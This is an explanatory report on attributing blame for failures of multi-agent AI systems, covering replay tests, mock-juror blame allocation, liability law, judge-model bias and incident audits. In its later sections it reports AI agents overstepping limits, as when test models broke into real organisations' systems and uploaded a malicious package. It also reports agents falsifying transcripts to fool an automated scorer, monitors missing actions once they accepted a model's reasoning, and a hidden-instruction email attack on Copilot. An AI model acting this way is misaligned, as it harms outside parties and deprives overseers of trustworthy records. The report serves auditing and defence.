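Labels that experts agreed on can still be disputed. Barke and colleagues relabelled some Who&When runs and found one whose original label was wrong by their definition. The orchestrator had recovered from the marked error by switching to another AI agent, and the run became unrecoverable only later, when an AI agent invented a file path.

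*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats disagreement among annotators as information and includes several perspectives in its benchmark. For the backup trace, a label showing that half the annotators chose the scanner and half chose the checker would be more useful than either name alone, because the developer would know there are two things to fix.

Sometimes no step in the trace caused the failure, because the test rejected a correct answer or the task was impossible. *Verifying the Verifiers* presents AutoTriage, which decides whether to attribute a failure to the AI agent or to the task. Its best version, in which GPT-5.2 Codex could run code and tests, came close to human agreement, with a kappa of 0.833. Weaker models too often attributed failures to the task and produced plausible defences of the AI agent. A company that used a weaker model to check its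 AI agents could therefore miss many of their mistakes.

### Rerunning the task with one step corrected

Most attribution methods predict what would have happened if a step had gone differently. In a replay test, the tester runs this alternative by restoring the system to its state just before the step, correcting the step and letting the AI agents continue.

One rerun is not enough, because the AI agents may behave differently each time. Suppose a tester continues the backup task 20 times from each of three points:

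| Starting point | Backup survives |
|---|---|
| After step 2, with the scanner's label corrected | 19 of 20 |
| After step 2, with the false label | 5 of 20 |
| After step 3, with the false label and the checker's approval | 0 of 20 |

Correcting the label raises the survival rate from 25% to 95%, which is strong evidence that the scanner's error contributed to the loss. The loss was still avoidable after step 2, because the checker caught the error in a quarter of the reruns. It was nearly inevitable after the checker's approval, although survival in 0 of 20 reruns is compatible with a true survival rate of up to about 14%. The same experiment therefore tests both definitions of the responsible step.

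Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that anyone who claims an earlier event caused an AI agent's failure should support the claim with this kind of experiment or a method validated by such experiments. They also show that restoring a system is harder than it looks. They saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes fail at random, then restored each state several times. The restored copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

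The saved states had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined when a tool would fail. Saving that position too made every copy match the original. A tester who compared the copies only with each other would have missed the problem. The mismatches never changed the final grade, but the experiment used a fixed policy instead of a language model, so their effect on real AI agents is unknown. Exact replay may also be impossible with models that run on a provider's servers, where the same input can produce different outputs. The tester then has to compare success rates over many reruns.

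Chen and colleagues used a limited replay test on TraceElephant. A language model proposed up to three suspicious steps and what each should have produced. The software then reran the task, changed the input at the suspicious step to steer the AI agent away from the error, and checked the next three steps. This raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%. The researchers did not run the task to the end because they had found that many failures came from design problems that one correction could not fix. The test therefore shows whether the agent's behaviour improved over those three steps, but not whether the task would have succeeded.

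*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) has the same AI agent redo a step and measures how much the distribution of outcomes shifts, so no one has to write a correction. Redoing an early step also changes everything after it, which can make early steps look more important than they were, so the method includes a rule to adjust for this. It uses the Shapley value to divide the effect among steps that interact, which could help when correcting one mistake is not enough. Its evidence so far comes from artificial cases with known causes.

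Replay can also create reference answers. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, which was built by inserting one error into each of many successful runs and keeping the 12,326 that then failed. These answers don't depend on an annotator's opinion about what would have happened. However, the runs average only 7.5 steps and each contains one deliberate error, so a method could do well on them and still struggle with a long run in which several things went wrong.

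A successful replay also doesn't show that the AI agent at the corrected step was at fault. Fault depends on whose job it was to prevent the loss, as it did for the engineer in the original case, and a tester has to find this in the system's design.

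## Dividing blame among an AI system, its user and its deployer

People can assign part of the blame for a harm to an AI system, but a court can order only a person or a company to pay, so someone has to decide who takes on the system's share.

People vary in how harshly they judge machines. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* cites two earlier studies. Awad and colleagues (2020) found that an automated car received less blame than its human co-driver when both made mistakes, while Franklin and colleagues (2021) found that automated drivers received more blame in the situations they tested. The paper adds an experiment on where people place blame when they can no longer assign it to the machine.

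### Four cases and three rounds of blame

The researchers recruited 199 US adults online as mock jurors. Each judged two of four invented cases, and in every case the victim lost $100,000:

| Case | What happened | Judgments that gave the AI system some fault |
|---|---|---|
| Fake kidnapping | A fan posted cloned recordings of an influencer's voice, only one of them made with the AI system, and a scammer used a recording to trick her husband | 15.6% |
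| Weight-loss plan | A man with a kidney condition followed an AI system's diet and a friend's advice to fast | 9.5% |
| Leaked manuscript | An editor uploaded a friend's unpublished novel to an AI system, which later gave excerpts to strangers | 39.6% |
| Data loss | A restaurant owner asked an AI system to fix his website, and it deleted a neighbour's business data from their shared server | 37.1% |

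The data loss case resembles the lost backup. The neighbour managed the server and had ignored two emails recommending backups. The AI system deleted the files without asking for approval.

Participants first learned a simplified legal definition of fault, which required a lack of care, but-for causation and foreseeable harm. They then divided the fault three times:

1. They divided it among the victim, the user, the deployer and the AI system.
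2. They learned that an AI system is not a legal person and divided the fault among the other three.
3. They learned how the law turns fault into damages, and divided the fault again while a calculator showed how much each defendant could owe.

Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks in both cases, 69 (36%) gave the AI system some fault at least once, mostly in the two cases where it had clearly contributed to the loss. The fault participants gave the system was at most weakly correlated with how far they thought everyday AI systems could plan (0.12) or feel (0.11), so seeing AI systems as humanlike explained little. One participant gave the system 65% of the fault for the data loss because it had not checked with anyone, and saw no reason to blame its deployer separately. Another gave it 35% but reasoned that the system could delete files only if the deployer's settings allowed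 it.

### Where the AI system's share went

In 97 judgments, the AI system had a share of fault that participants had to reassign in the second round. Three participants began with the same percentages for the leaked manuscript and reassigned the system's 15% differently:

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round, all three participants | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| Second round, first participant | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
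| Second round, second participant | 12 | 47 | 41 | – |
| Second round, third participant | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

The first participant moved the AI system's whole share to the deployer. The second divided it among the victim, the user and the deployer in proportion to their existing shares. The third raised the victim's and user's shares and lowered the deployer's. Under comparative negligence, this last change would reduce the victim's maximum recovery from $90,000 to $75,000.

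The researchers call blame that moves from the AI system to the victim or the user "leakage", and they measured it in two ways. If the deployer should take all the blame moved from the AI system, blame leaked in 71 of the 97 judgments (73%). It went to the victim alone in 23, the user alone in 31 and both in 17. If the deployer's, user's and victim's shares should all grow in proportion, blame leaked in 26 of 95 judgments (27%), excluding two that had given the AI system all the fault.

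The choice between the two figures depends on what one thinks the deployer owes. The 73% figure fits the view that a deployer should answer for its AI system as an employer answers for an employee. In one Pennsylvania case, a jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer. The court added the two, and the 64% total put the employer over the state's 60% threshold for joint and several liability. The 27% figure fits the view that the AI system is more like a bankrupt defendant, whose unpaid share American law usually redistributes in proportion to fault.

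Even the lower figure may somewhat overestimate the effect of removing the AI system. Every participant lost that option in the second round, so there was no comparison group to show how much people revise their percentages even when the options stay the same.

The experiment still shows that the list of parties offered to a judge can change the shares of blame, and not always in proportion. The same could happen with software. If a program receives only three names, it will return three shares that add up to 100%, and a user can't tell that it would have assigned 30% to a fourth party. A carefully designed tool could run the case with and without the AI system on the list, report both results, and state the rule it used to reassign the system's share.

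### Ranking the parties and crossing thresholds

The researchers also used the answers to test the Path Model. Participants said whether each party caused the harm, meant to cause it, had a duty to prevent it and could have prevented it. The model predicts that, among parties that caused the harm unintentionally, those with both the duty and the ability to prevent it will receive the most fault, and those with neither will receive the least.

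In the second round, the higher-ranked party received at least as large a share of the fault as the lower-ranked one in 84% of pairs, compared with 58% with shuffled shares. But two parties with identical answers received shares within 10 percentage points in only 37% of pairs, compared with 27% after shuffling. Yes-or-no answers about cause, duty and ability can therefore be used to rank parties by fault, though they are a poor basis for percentages.

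The third round tested whether jurors change their findings of fault to avoid a liability cliff, such as a rule that a victim who is 50% at fault recovers nothing. Only 10 of the 258 judgments made under a rule with a cliff moved across it, compared with 3 of 131 in the comparison group. None of the four rules had a detectable effect alone, but together they made a finding on the side of the cliff that favored the victim 3.9 percentage points more likely (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6). The test was weaker for the two rules about the victim's own fault, because only 23% and 40% of the relevant judgments started close enough to the cliff on the side that hurt the victim.

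The few people who moved a fault percentage across a threshold did not mention the rule in their explanations. One lowered the victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough to save the claim, and otherwise repeated the earlier reasons. Another raised the deployer's fault from 10% to 51% by assuming that the deployer had led the user to believe the manuscript would be safe, which the case did not state. An auditor who read only these explanations would not learn that a threshold might have influenced the percentages.

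### Who should answer for an AI system

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a responsibility gap. If neither the developer nor the user could predict or control what a machine would do, it seems unfair to blame them, and the machine can't be held responsible either. However, somebody chose to release or use an unpredictable system, and that choice can be careless even if nobody could have foreseen the particular error. Similarly, California's AB 316 prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on its autonomy as a defence in itself, according to *Acting with AI*.

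Madeleine Clare Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone describes the opposite problem, in which the nearest person takes too much of the blame. If the deployer should have taken all the blame, the mock jurors moved blame to the user in 48 of their 97 judgments, which gives this worry some support. But the nearest person is sometimes the right one to blame. In *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers were responsible for checking their citations, but they filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented and kept defending it after others questioned whether the decisions existed. Elish's idea is a good reason to ask how much control the nearest person had, but it doesn't show that this person should be excused.

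Principal-agent accounts start from the law of delegation. They treat the AI system as acting on behalf of a principal, whoever hands over the task. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, explain that a principal can be liable for choosing the agent badly, for supervising it badly, or vicariously for what it does within the task. These rules are attractive because they already exist and adjust to the risk. An AI agent that designs a public library and orders the materials needs closer supervision than one that books a holiday.

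Agency law fits AI systems poorly in other respects. It requires both sides to agree to the relationship, and Gabison and Xian accept that current AI systems can't do so. Supervision is also harder when a model may flatter or deceive the person checking its work. If AI agents from several companies cause a harm together and a court can't separate their contributions, it may hold each company liable for the full loss. Gabison and Xian therefore recommend that the companies agree by contract in advance which risks each will bear.

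*Acting with AI* applies rules from employment and contracting to the harmful step rather than to the incident as a whole. In one of its cases, a man asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). He had set the goal and the agent had chosen the means, so the paper compares him to a client who hires an independent contractor and is generally not liable for the contractor's methods. The developer or deployer would be liable if the system could make such a commitment without confirmation, though the man would share the fault if he had knowingly given it authority to pay.

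The paper gives different answers for other kinds of step:

| Harmful step | Who would usually be liable |
|---|---|
| A person controls the system closely, as with a calculator | The maker if the tool is defective, under ordinary product law |
| The system chooses the means to a person's goal | The developer or deployer, unless the person controlled or knowingly approved the means |
| A person follows the system's advice | The developer if the system hid its sources and uncertainty, or the person if they ignored clear warnings |
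| The system abandons the person's goal | The developer, under strict product liability |

This approach suits automated attribution because a log can record most of the facts that distinguish these cases, including whether a person set a goal, whether a chain of steps connects that goal to the harm, whether the system had permission, and whether it asked for confirmation before a high-risk act. In the lost backup case, deleting files was a means to the manager's goal, and the system asked for approval. The dispute would then be about what information the reviewers were given in the approval request.

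But the company most likely to be sued often controls the log. *Acting with AI* would let courts draw conclusions against a company whose records are missing or incomplete. The contractor comparison also has an important limit, because a human contractor is liable for their own mistakes and an AI system can't be. Passing the liability to the developer therefore needs a further argument. The paper bases this argument on product law, treating the lack of a safeguard as a design defect.

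Other scholars would rely on product liability from the start. Under strict product liability, a victim has to prove that a defect caused the harm but not that the maker was careless. Users have difficulty noticing defects in an AI system and usually can't repair them, so the provider can often prevent the accident at the lowest cost. The provider can also insure against the loss and spread the expense across its customers, an argument that a California judge made about manufacturers in 1944. But Gabison and Xian point out that providers can't anticipate every use of their systems and may face risks they can't estimate. US courts also decide case by case whether software is a product or a service, and liability for harm caused by a service usually depends on whether the provider took reasonable care. In the European Union, a directive covering products released from December 9, 2026 treats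 software, including AI systems, as a product.

### Colorado's rule for developers and deployers

In the mock-juror cases, one company had both developed and deployed the AI system, but in practice the developer and deployer are often different companies. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, approved in May 2026, applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027 in areas such as jobs, housing, lending, insurance and health care. If an automated system materially influenced such a decision and someone sues for unlawful discrimination, the court must allocate fault among developers and deployers "based on their relative fault for the violation".

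A developer is liable under this provision only to the extent that the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, advertised or otherwise provided for. The deployer remains liable for its own acts and omissions. The law creates no new joint and several liability and no new basis for assigning part of the fault to the claimant. It also generally voids contract terms that would make one company cover another's liability for the other's part in the discrimination. This limits the private bargaining that Gabison and Xian favour.

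Colorado's list of parties doesn't include the AI system, so the system can't be assigned a share of the fault. But the law doesn't define relative fault or give a method for calculating it. Software would also have to work out which of the law's terms applies to each party in a report. An employer that screens job applicants with another company's system is the deployer under this law, although an incident report might call it the user.

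*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* proposes making careless deployers and users jointly and severally liable for harms caused by generative AI. A victim could then collect from the deployer even if jurors had shifted blame to a user with no money. The proposal would not help if jurors shifted blame only to the victim.

### Do language models favour their own developer?

A language model that divides blame may have to judge a system made by the company that trained it. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested for a related bias by asking 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Other models scored how favourable each answer was. Finke and Casper then estimated how much more favourably models discussed their own company, after accounting for differences between models, stories, prompts and scorers.

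On a scale where 1 means complete favouritism, the estimates were 0.15 for xAI, 0.08 for DeepSeek, 0.05 for Anthropic and 0.04 for OpenAI. There was no evidence of favouritism for Google, Meta or Alibaba. At the four companies with a bias, the newest models showed the least bias, either because they are fairer or because they are better at recognising a test. The models that scored the answers were not told who had written them, and they showed no favouritism.

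Language models can rate the same content differently depending on who they are told produced it. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models rate sets of story ideas that a model had selected. Selections averaged about 4.9 out of 7 when labelled as the judge's own and about 4.5 when labelled as another language model's, whether or not the label was true. Without labels, the judges' apparent preference for their own selections disappeared once the researchers accounted for quality and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything similar scores.

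Hiding names may not remove every bias, though. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves. None of these three studies tested how models divide blame for a harm, so they give reason to suspect a bias in attribution but don't measure one.

A swap test could measure it. The tester writes one incident report and changes only the name of the company that developed the AI system. Models from several companies then divide the fault many times for each version. These invented results show the average share each group gives the developer:

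| Developer named in the report | Company A's model | Other companies' models |
|---|---|---|
| Company A | 22% | 27% |
| Company B | 30% | 29% |
| Difference | 8 points | 2 points |

Company A's model favours its own developer by 8 points, but the other models also favour company A by 2 points, perhaps because of its reputation. Subtracting those 2 points leaves 6 points of apparent favouritism, worth $6,000 on a $100,000 loss. None of the other models should be made by A or B. The tester should also check who receives the missing 6 points of blame, because a deployer, a user or a victim could end up paying for them.

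A second swap would test whether a model favours AI systems in general. In the lost backup case, the tester could replace the AI agent with a human contractor who has the same instructions, access and information. The model should rate causal contribution separately from fault. A human contractor can have legal duties that an AI system can't, which may justify a difference in fault. But if both did the same thing, a difference in causal contribution would be hard to defend.

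Another way to test an attribution tool for favouritism could be to replace company names with neutral labels and see whether the shares of blame change. *Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of how models treat countries in conflict, used a similar check, having models score some pairs of answers again with the countries' names hidden. If hiding the names removes the favouritism, the tool can hide them routinely. If it doesn't, the trace may contain other clues to the developer, and a model from a company with no stake in the incident would be a safer choice.

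## What automated attribution can add to an incident audit

An organisation that audits AI incidents may want to sort thousands of reports, find out what caused one incident, or decide who should pay or be punished. Software that is good enough for sorting may still be unfit for the other two tasks, which need better evidence and where mistakes do more damage:

| Task | Worst mistake | Evidence needed | Accuracy needed |
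|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting reports | Overlooking a serious incident | News stories or short official reports | Few serious incidents missed, even at the price of false alarms |
| Investigating one incident | Closing the case with the wrong cause | Traces, prompts, settings and access to the AI system | The real cause is on a short list that people then test |
| Imposing a sanction | Punishing the wrong party | All of the above, plus each party's duties and its reply | Each finding holds up on its own, however good the software is on average |

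### Sorting reports

Two public collections, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, draw on news articles. Entries in the AI Incident Database list the alleged developer, deployer and harmed parties. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), the database also classifies incidents by features such as sector, type of harm and whether the system was still in development. These labels can show trends, but they depend on what the journalist chose to report.

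The labels can also group incidents that have little in common. Ezell and colleagues cite two accidents involving the same self-driving vehicle, one after it braked unexpectedly and the other after it misidentified a stop sign. A database could record both as collisions that caused injuries. In another case they cite, a malicious email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal private data. Public notices don't show whether Copilot misidentified the hidden text as a request from its user, or identified it as malicious and followed it anyway.

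Automated coding can also miss accusations. Claude Haiku 4.5 missed about one in six of the headlines that assigned blame in Ahmed's measles study. A database coded this way would undercount accusations, but it could still show whether they were becoming more common.

It is harder to know how many incidents a search has missed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) describes a review of about 141,000 test runs that found three incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. The review missed a set of runs with internet access, one of which contained a fourth break-in. By September, Anthropic had scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the scan found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is reassuring, but four known incidents are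 too few to estimate how many unknown ones such a scan would miss.

Official reports may not contain much more than news stories do. Under California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, a developer's report of a serious incident includes the date, the reasons it qualifies as one, and a short, plain description. California also asks whether the incident involved internal use of the model. This is enough to sort incidents, but neither state asks for the trace or the cause. In a draft of its code of practice for general-purpose AI, the EU did ask for the chain of events and a root cause analysis, but Ezell and colleagues point out that it had not described how to do such an analysis or what information to use.

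### Finding where to look in a trace

Once investigators have a trace, software can suggest which part to read first. Duan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RecordRoute*, present a small program that does this without a language model. Its input is the trace of a failed run, split into records. Each record has a step number, the name of an AI agent, some text, and details such as its position in the run. The program works in four steps:

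1. It removes the header that identifies the AI agent and the step, and turns the remaining text into numbers that represent the words and word fragments in it.
2. It scores every record and selects the one with the highest score.
3. It takes the AI agent and the step number from that record's header.
4. A second classifier uses the text and details of that record to name the type of error.

The program learns its scores from failed runs in which the decisive error is already known. It compares that error with other records from the same run, and estimates the probability that record i contains the error and record j does not as

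σ(w · (φᵢ − φⱼ)),

where φᵢ and φⱼ are the numbers that represent the two records, w is the set of learned weights, and σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. Anything the two records have in common cancels out, so the program learns from the differences between an error and its later symptoms.

RecordRoute found the right step in 90.9% of runs on Who&When Pro, where researchers inserted the errors on purpose. It got the AI agent, the step and the type of error all right in 77.5% of runs. This fell to 69.3% when the second classifier read the whole trace instead of the selected record.

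Results were much worse on failures that arose naturally. RecordRoute found the right step in 27.1% of TraceElephant's runs and 37.5% of 126 runs from Who&When. Its top three choices included the right step in 77.8% of those Who&When runs, which average about nine steps. Three random choices would include it in about 35% of them.

Another experiment suggests why inserted errors are easier to find. When Duan and colleagues masked the content words and numbers in Who&When Pro, leaving punctuation, word lengths and some common words, the program still found the right step in 86.8% of runs. The masking removed almost all of the records' meaning, so the program was probably recognising some pattern in how inserted errors look. It also depended on having seen similar systems. On agent frameworks left out of its training, it found the right step in 49.0% of runs, while always choosing the last step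 would have been right in 49.4%.

RecordRoute takes about nine milliseconds per run on an ordinary processor, so it could easily rank the steps in a large backlog of failures. But the ranking comes with no explanation, and an auditor examining a new kind of system should not treat the top-ranked step as a finding.

### An error budget for 100 failures

Duan and colleagues also tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 128 of the Who&When Pro runs without giving it labelled examples. It named the right AI agent in 74.2% of them and the right step in 67.2%. The table scales these results to 100 failures, alongside Claude Opus 5's results on the 28 hand-crafted Who&When runs. The figures are based on the assumption that a model that finds the right step also names the right AI agent.

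| Model and test | Right step | Right AI agent, wrong step | Wrong AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, inserted errors | 67 | 7 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 5, natural errors | 36 | 46 | 18 |

The tests are too different to show which model is better. The second test is closer to a real audit, but with only 28 runs its figures are rough.

If a developer used Opus 5's answers to decide what to fix, 64 of 100 repairs would start at the wrong step. This would waste time, but the developer would probably notice when the system kept failing. If a company used the answers to decide which supplier's AI agent was at fault, 18 of 100 accusations would be wrong, and nothing would later reveal the mistakes.

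A reviewer can catch some of these errors. If the reviewer rejects 80% of the 64 wrong steps, 13 remain. If the reviewer trusts the software and rejects only 20%, 51 remain. Raising the software's step accuracy by ten percentage points would remove only ten errors before review. An organisation therefore needs to know how often its reviewers catch errors, as well as how accurate its software is.

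The budget also leaves out every party that isn't in the trace, such as the engineer in the lost backup case.

### Who caused the break-ins in Anthropic's tests?

All four break-ins happened during exercises in which a model had to hack into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic stated in the prompt that there was no internet access and set no limits on where to look. But a misconfiguration in an environment built by Irregular, an outside testing company, had left the internet connection open.

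Anthropic considers the incident involving Claude Mythos 5 the most worrying. The model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It said the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulated. In September, Anthropic concluded that the models had also been reckless and that some had explained away strong evidence. It conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had written.

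The two accounts are consistent on but-for causation. The break-ins would not have happened if the connection had been closed, or if the models had stopped when they reached real systems. Anthropic changed its judgment of how much of the problem lay in the models' conduct, and that judgment depended on evidence that was not in the original traces.

An investigator would need different records to test each possible cause:

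| Possible cause | Records | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Open connection | Network settings, change logs, and messages between Anthropic and Irregular | Find out who had the job of closing and checking it |
| Prompt that denied internet access and set no limits | The full prompt and its earlier versions | Rerun with clear limits |
| Model that discounted contrary evidence | Tool outputs, the model's written reasoning, and access to the model | Rerun with stronger evidence |
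| No working way to give up | The code for ending a task, and its error logs | Rerun with a working exit |
| Training choices | Training records and saved versions of the model | Compare versions trained differently |
| Lack of live monitoring | Monitor settings and alerts | Run the monitors on the old traces |

Anthropic ran several of these tests and found that missing evidence was not the whole problem. To check whether Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence, the researchers showed the run's tool outputs, one at a time, to separate copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system, while the model's reasoning in the original run had clearly done so for about 1% of actions. The researchers then restarted the run just before the model committed to the upload, and added signs that the internet was real. Mythos 5 acknowledged this possibility in 88% of reruns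 instead of 11%, but carried on about as often as before. When a single added line stated outright that the system was live, the model dropped its original plan, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to upload the package.

The prompt's effect is harder to assess. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of reruns when it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. This casts some doubt on Anthropic's suggestion in July that clear limits in the prompt would probably have kept Claude off the internet, because Mythos 5's run lasted more than 1,800 actions.

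Software that gave one cause for all four incidents would be wrong about some of them. Claude Opus 4.7 knew that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. In reruns, more evidence that the company was real made almost no difference to how often the model engaged with the site, while a banner forbidding access reduced the rate from about 69% to 23%. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task eight times, but a fault in Anthropic's software kept the run going.

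Reruns also changed the assessment of the fourth model, an unreleased research model that stopped attacking when it recognised a real company. In July, Anthropic presented this as an encouraging sign. When the researchers later restarted the run from that point, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the good outcome in the original run may have been luck.

### An account written by one of the parties

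Anthropic trained the models, ran the tests, chose Irregular as its partner and wrote both accounts. It disclosed some facts that reflect badly on it, including that it had left certain alignment exercises out of Mythos 5's final training, which it now considers a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour. These admissions make the account more credible, but they don't settle how to divide responsibility between Anthropic and Irregular. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that Irregular attributed incidents involving several AI companies to the same problem with its test environment, and would not give details while its own investigation continued.

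Anthropic's researchers also relied heavily on language models to classify Claude's answers. They could not check every classification, and they trust comparisons between conditions more than single percentages, which is sensible because a grader that is too lenient in both conditions can still detect a difference between them. But comparing conditions doesn't remove the risk that a model will rate its own developer's systems favourably.

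METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate the incidents with access to transcripts and to Anthropic's employees. According to The Decoder, METR thinks outside investigators also need to run the models and try to reproduce the behaviour. An investigator who has only the published account can check the reasoning in it but can't rerun the tests that led Anthropic to change its view.

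### A procedure for using the software

These cases suggest a procedure in which software proposes and tests explanations, but people decide:

1. Save the trace, prompts, settings and model version, along with logs from systems that the AI agents could not alter.
2. List the parties before running the software. Include people and companies that never appear in the trace, and allow the answer "unknown".
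3. Require the software to cite a record for every finding. Keep findings about causation, knowledge and duty separate, and mark whether each record shows an event or only what a party claimed.
4. Repeat the analysis with paraphrased reports and swapped names, and with the AI agents' written reasoning removed. Report every finding that changes.
5. Where possible, replay the run several times with the suspected cause corrected, and compare the results with unchanged reruns.
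6. Have a reviewer examine the evidence and write down a provisional view before seeing the software's verdict. Let the parties reply before anyone imposes a sanction.

The first step is urgent because traces can expire. Anthropic didn't find the January Opus 4.6 break-in until August. In 2025, Ezell and colleagues reported that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, so an investigator examining a customer's AI agent after seven months might have found nothing left.

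Fixing the list of parties beforehand makes it harder to leave some out and quietly shift their blame to the rest. For the Anthropic incidents, the list should include the staff who agreed on the test conditions with Irregular, even though the traces cover only the models' part in events.

Anthropic's monitoring tests show why the fourth step removes the reasoning. When one language-model monitor could read Mythos 5's reasoning, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because it accepted the model's claims about a simulation and treated the actions as allowed. Without the reasoning, it flagged about 50%. But the same monitor would probably have missed the research model's attack if that model had not written about the harm it was causing. Investigators should therefore run the analysis both with and without the reasoning.

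An investigation that aims only to prevent another incident doesn't need to divide the blame. In July, Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible. This encourages a company to fix everything within its control, but it doesn't determine what Irregular owes anyone. Software that always assigns percentages of blame would do so even if investigators hadn't asked for that, and people might later use those percentages to justify a sanction.

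### Deferring to the verdict

One objection to the procedure is that busy reviewers will accept whatever the software concludes. Writing down their own view first lets them compare it with the software's, but a reviewer who is unsure may still defer to the software. This could happen often with long traces, since even the annotators of *LongRCA Bench* usually chose different steps when they worked independently.

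An organisation can measure how often reviewers catch wrong verdicts by occasionally giving them one on a case whose cause it already knows. If they reject 80% of these verdicts, the more optimistic version of the error budget applies. If they reject only 20%, human review adds little protection, and the organisation should use the software only to sort reports and suggest where to look. Reviewers would have to know that these tests take place, but not which cases are tests. Showing them three possible steps in random order, instead of one confident answer, could also make them read more of the trace.

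### Writing records for the software

Another objection is that parties will learn what the software looks for and write their records to suit it. AI agents have already tried this. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

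Many of the AI agents had received impossible tasks. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check whether they had solved the tasks in the intended way, so they looked for ways to falsify the transcripts. They developed a technique that made the transcript show a different command from the one the system ran. Wijk and colleagues found successful falsification in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, always on a small scale. At least 20% of the AI agents had expressed clear interest in tampering. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people.

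People can shape records too. A company that knows its auditor's software checks for human approval can add an approval button without giving employees time to review what they are approving. The trace would then contain an approval for every action, and the software might clear the company and blame an employee.

Despite both problems, investigators should still judge incidents from traces rather than from news stories or a company's own summary, which are easier to shape. The better protection is to compare records that different parties control. A cloud provider's log could reveal that the command in a transcript was not the one that ran, and a short time between a request and its approval could show that nobody read the request. Comparing records will take some work because, as *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* notes, raw logs lack a standard format, although the OpenTelemetry project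 is defining shared conventions. Investigators should also keep some checks unannounced, because a party that knows about a test in advance can prepare a record for it.
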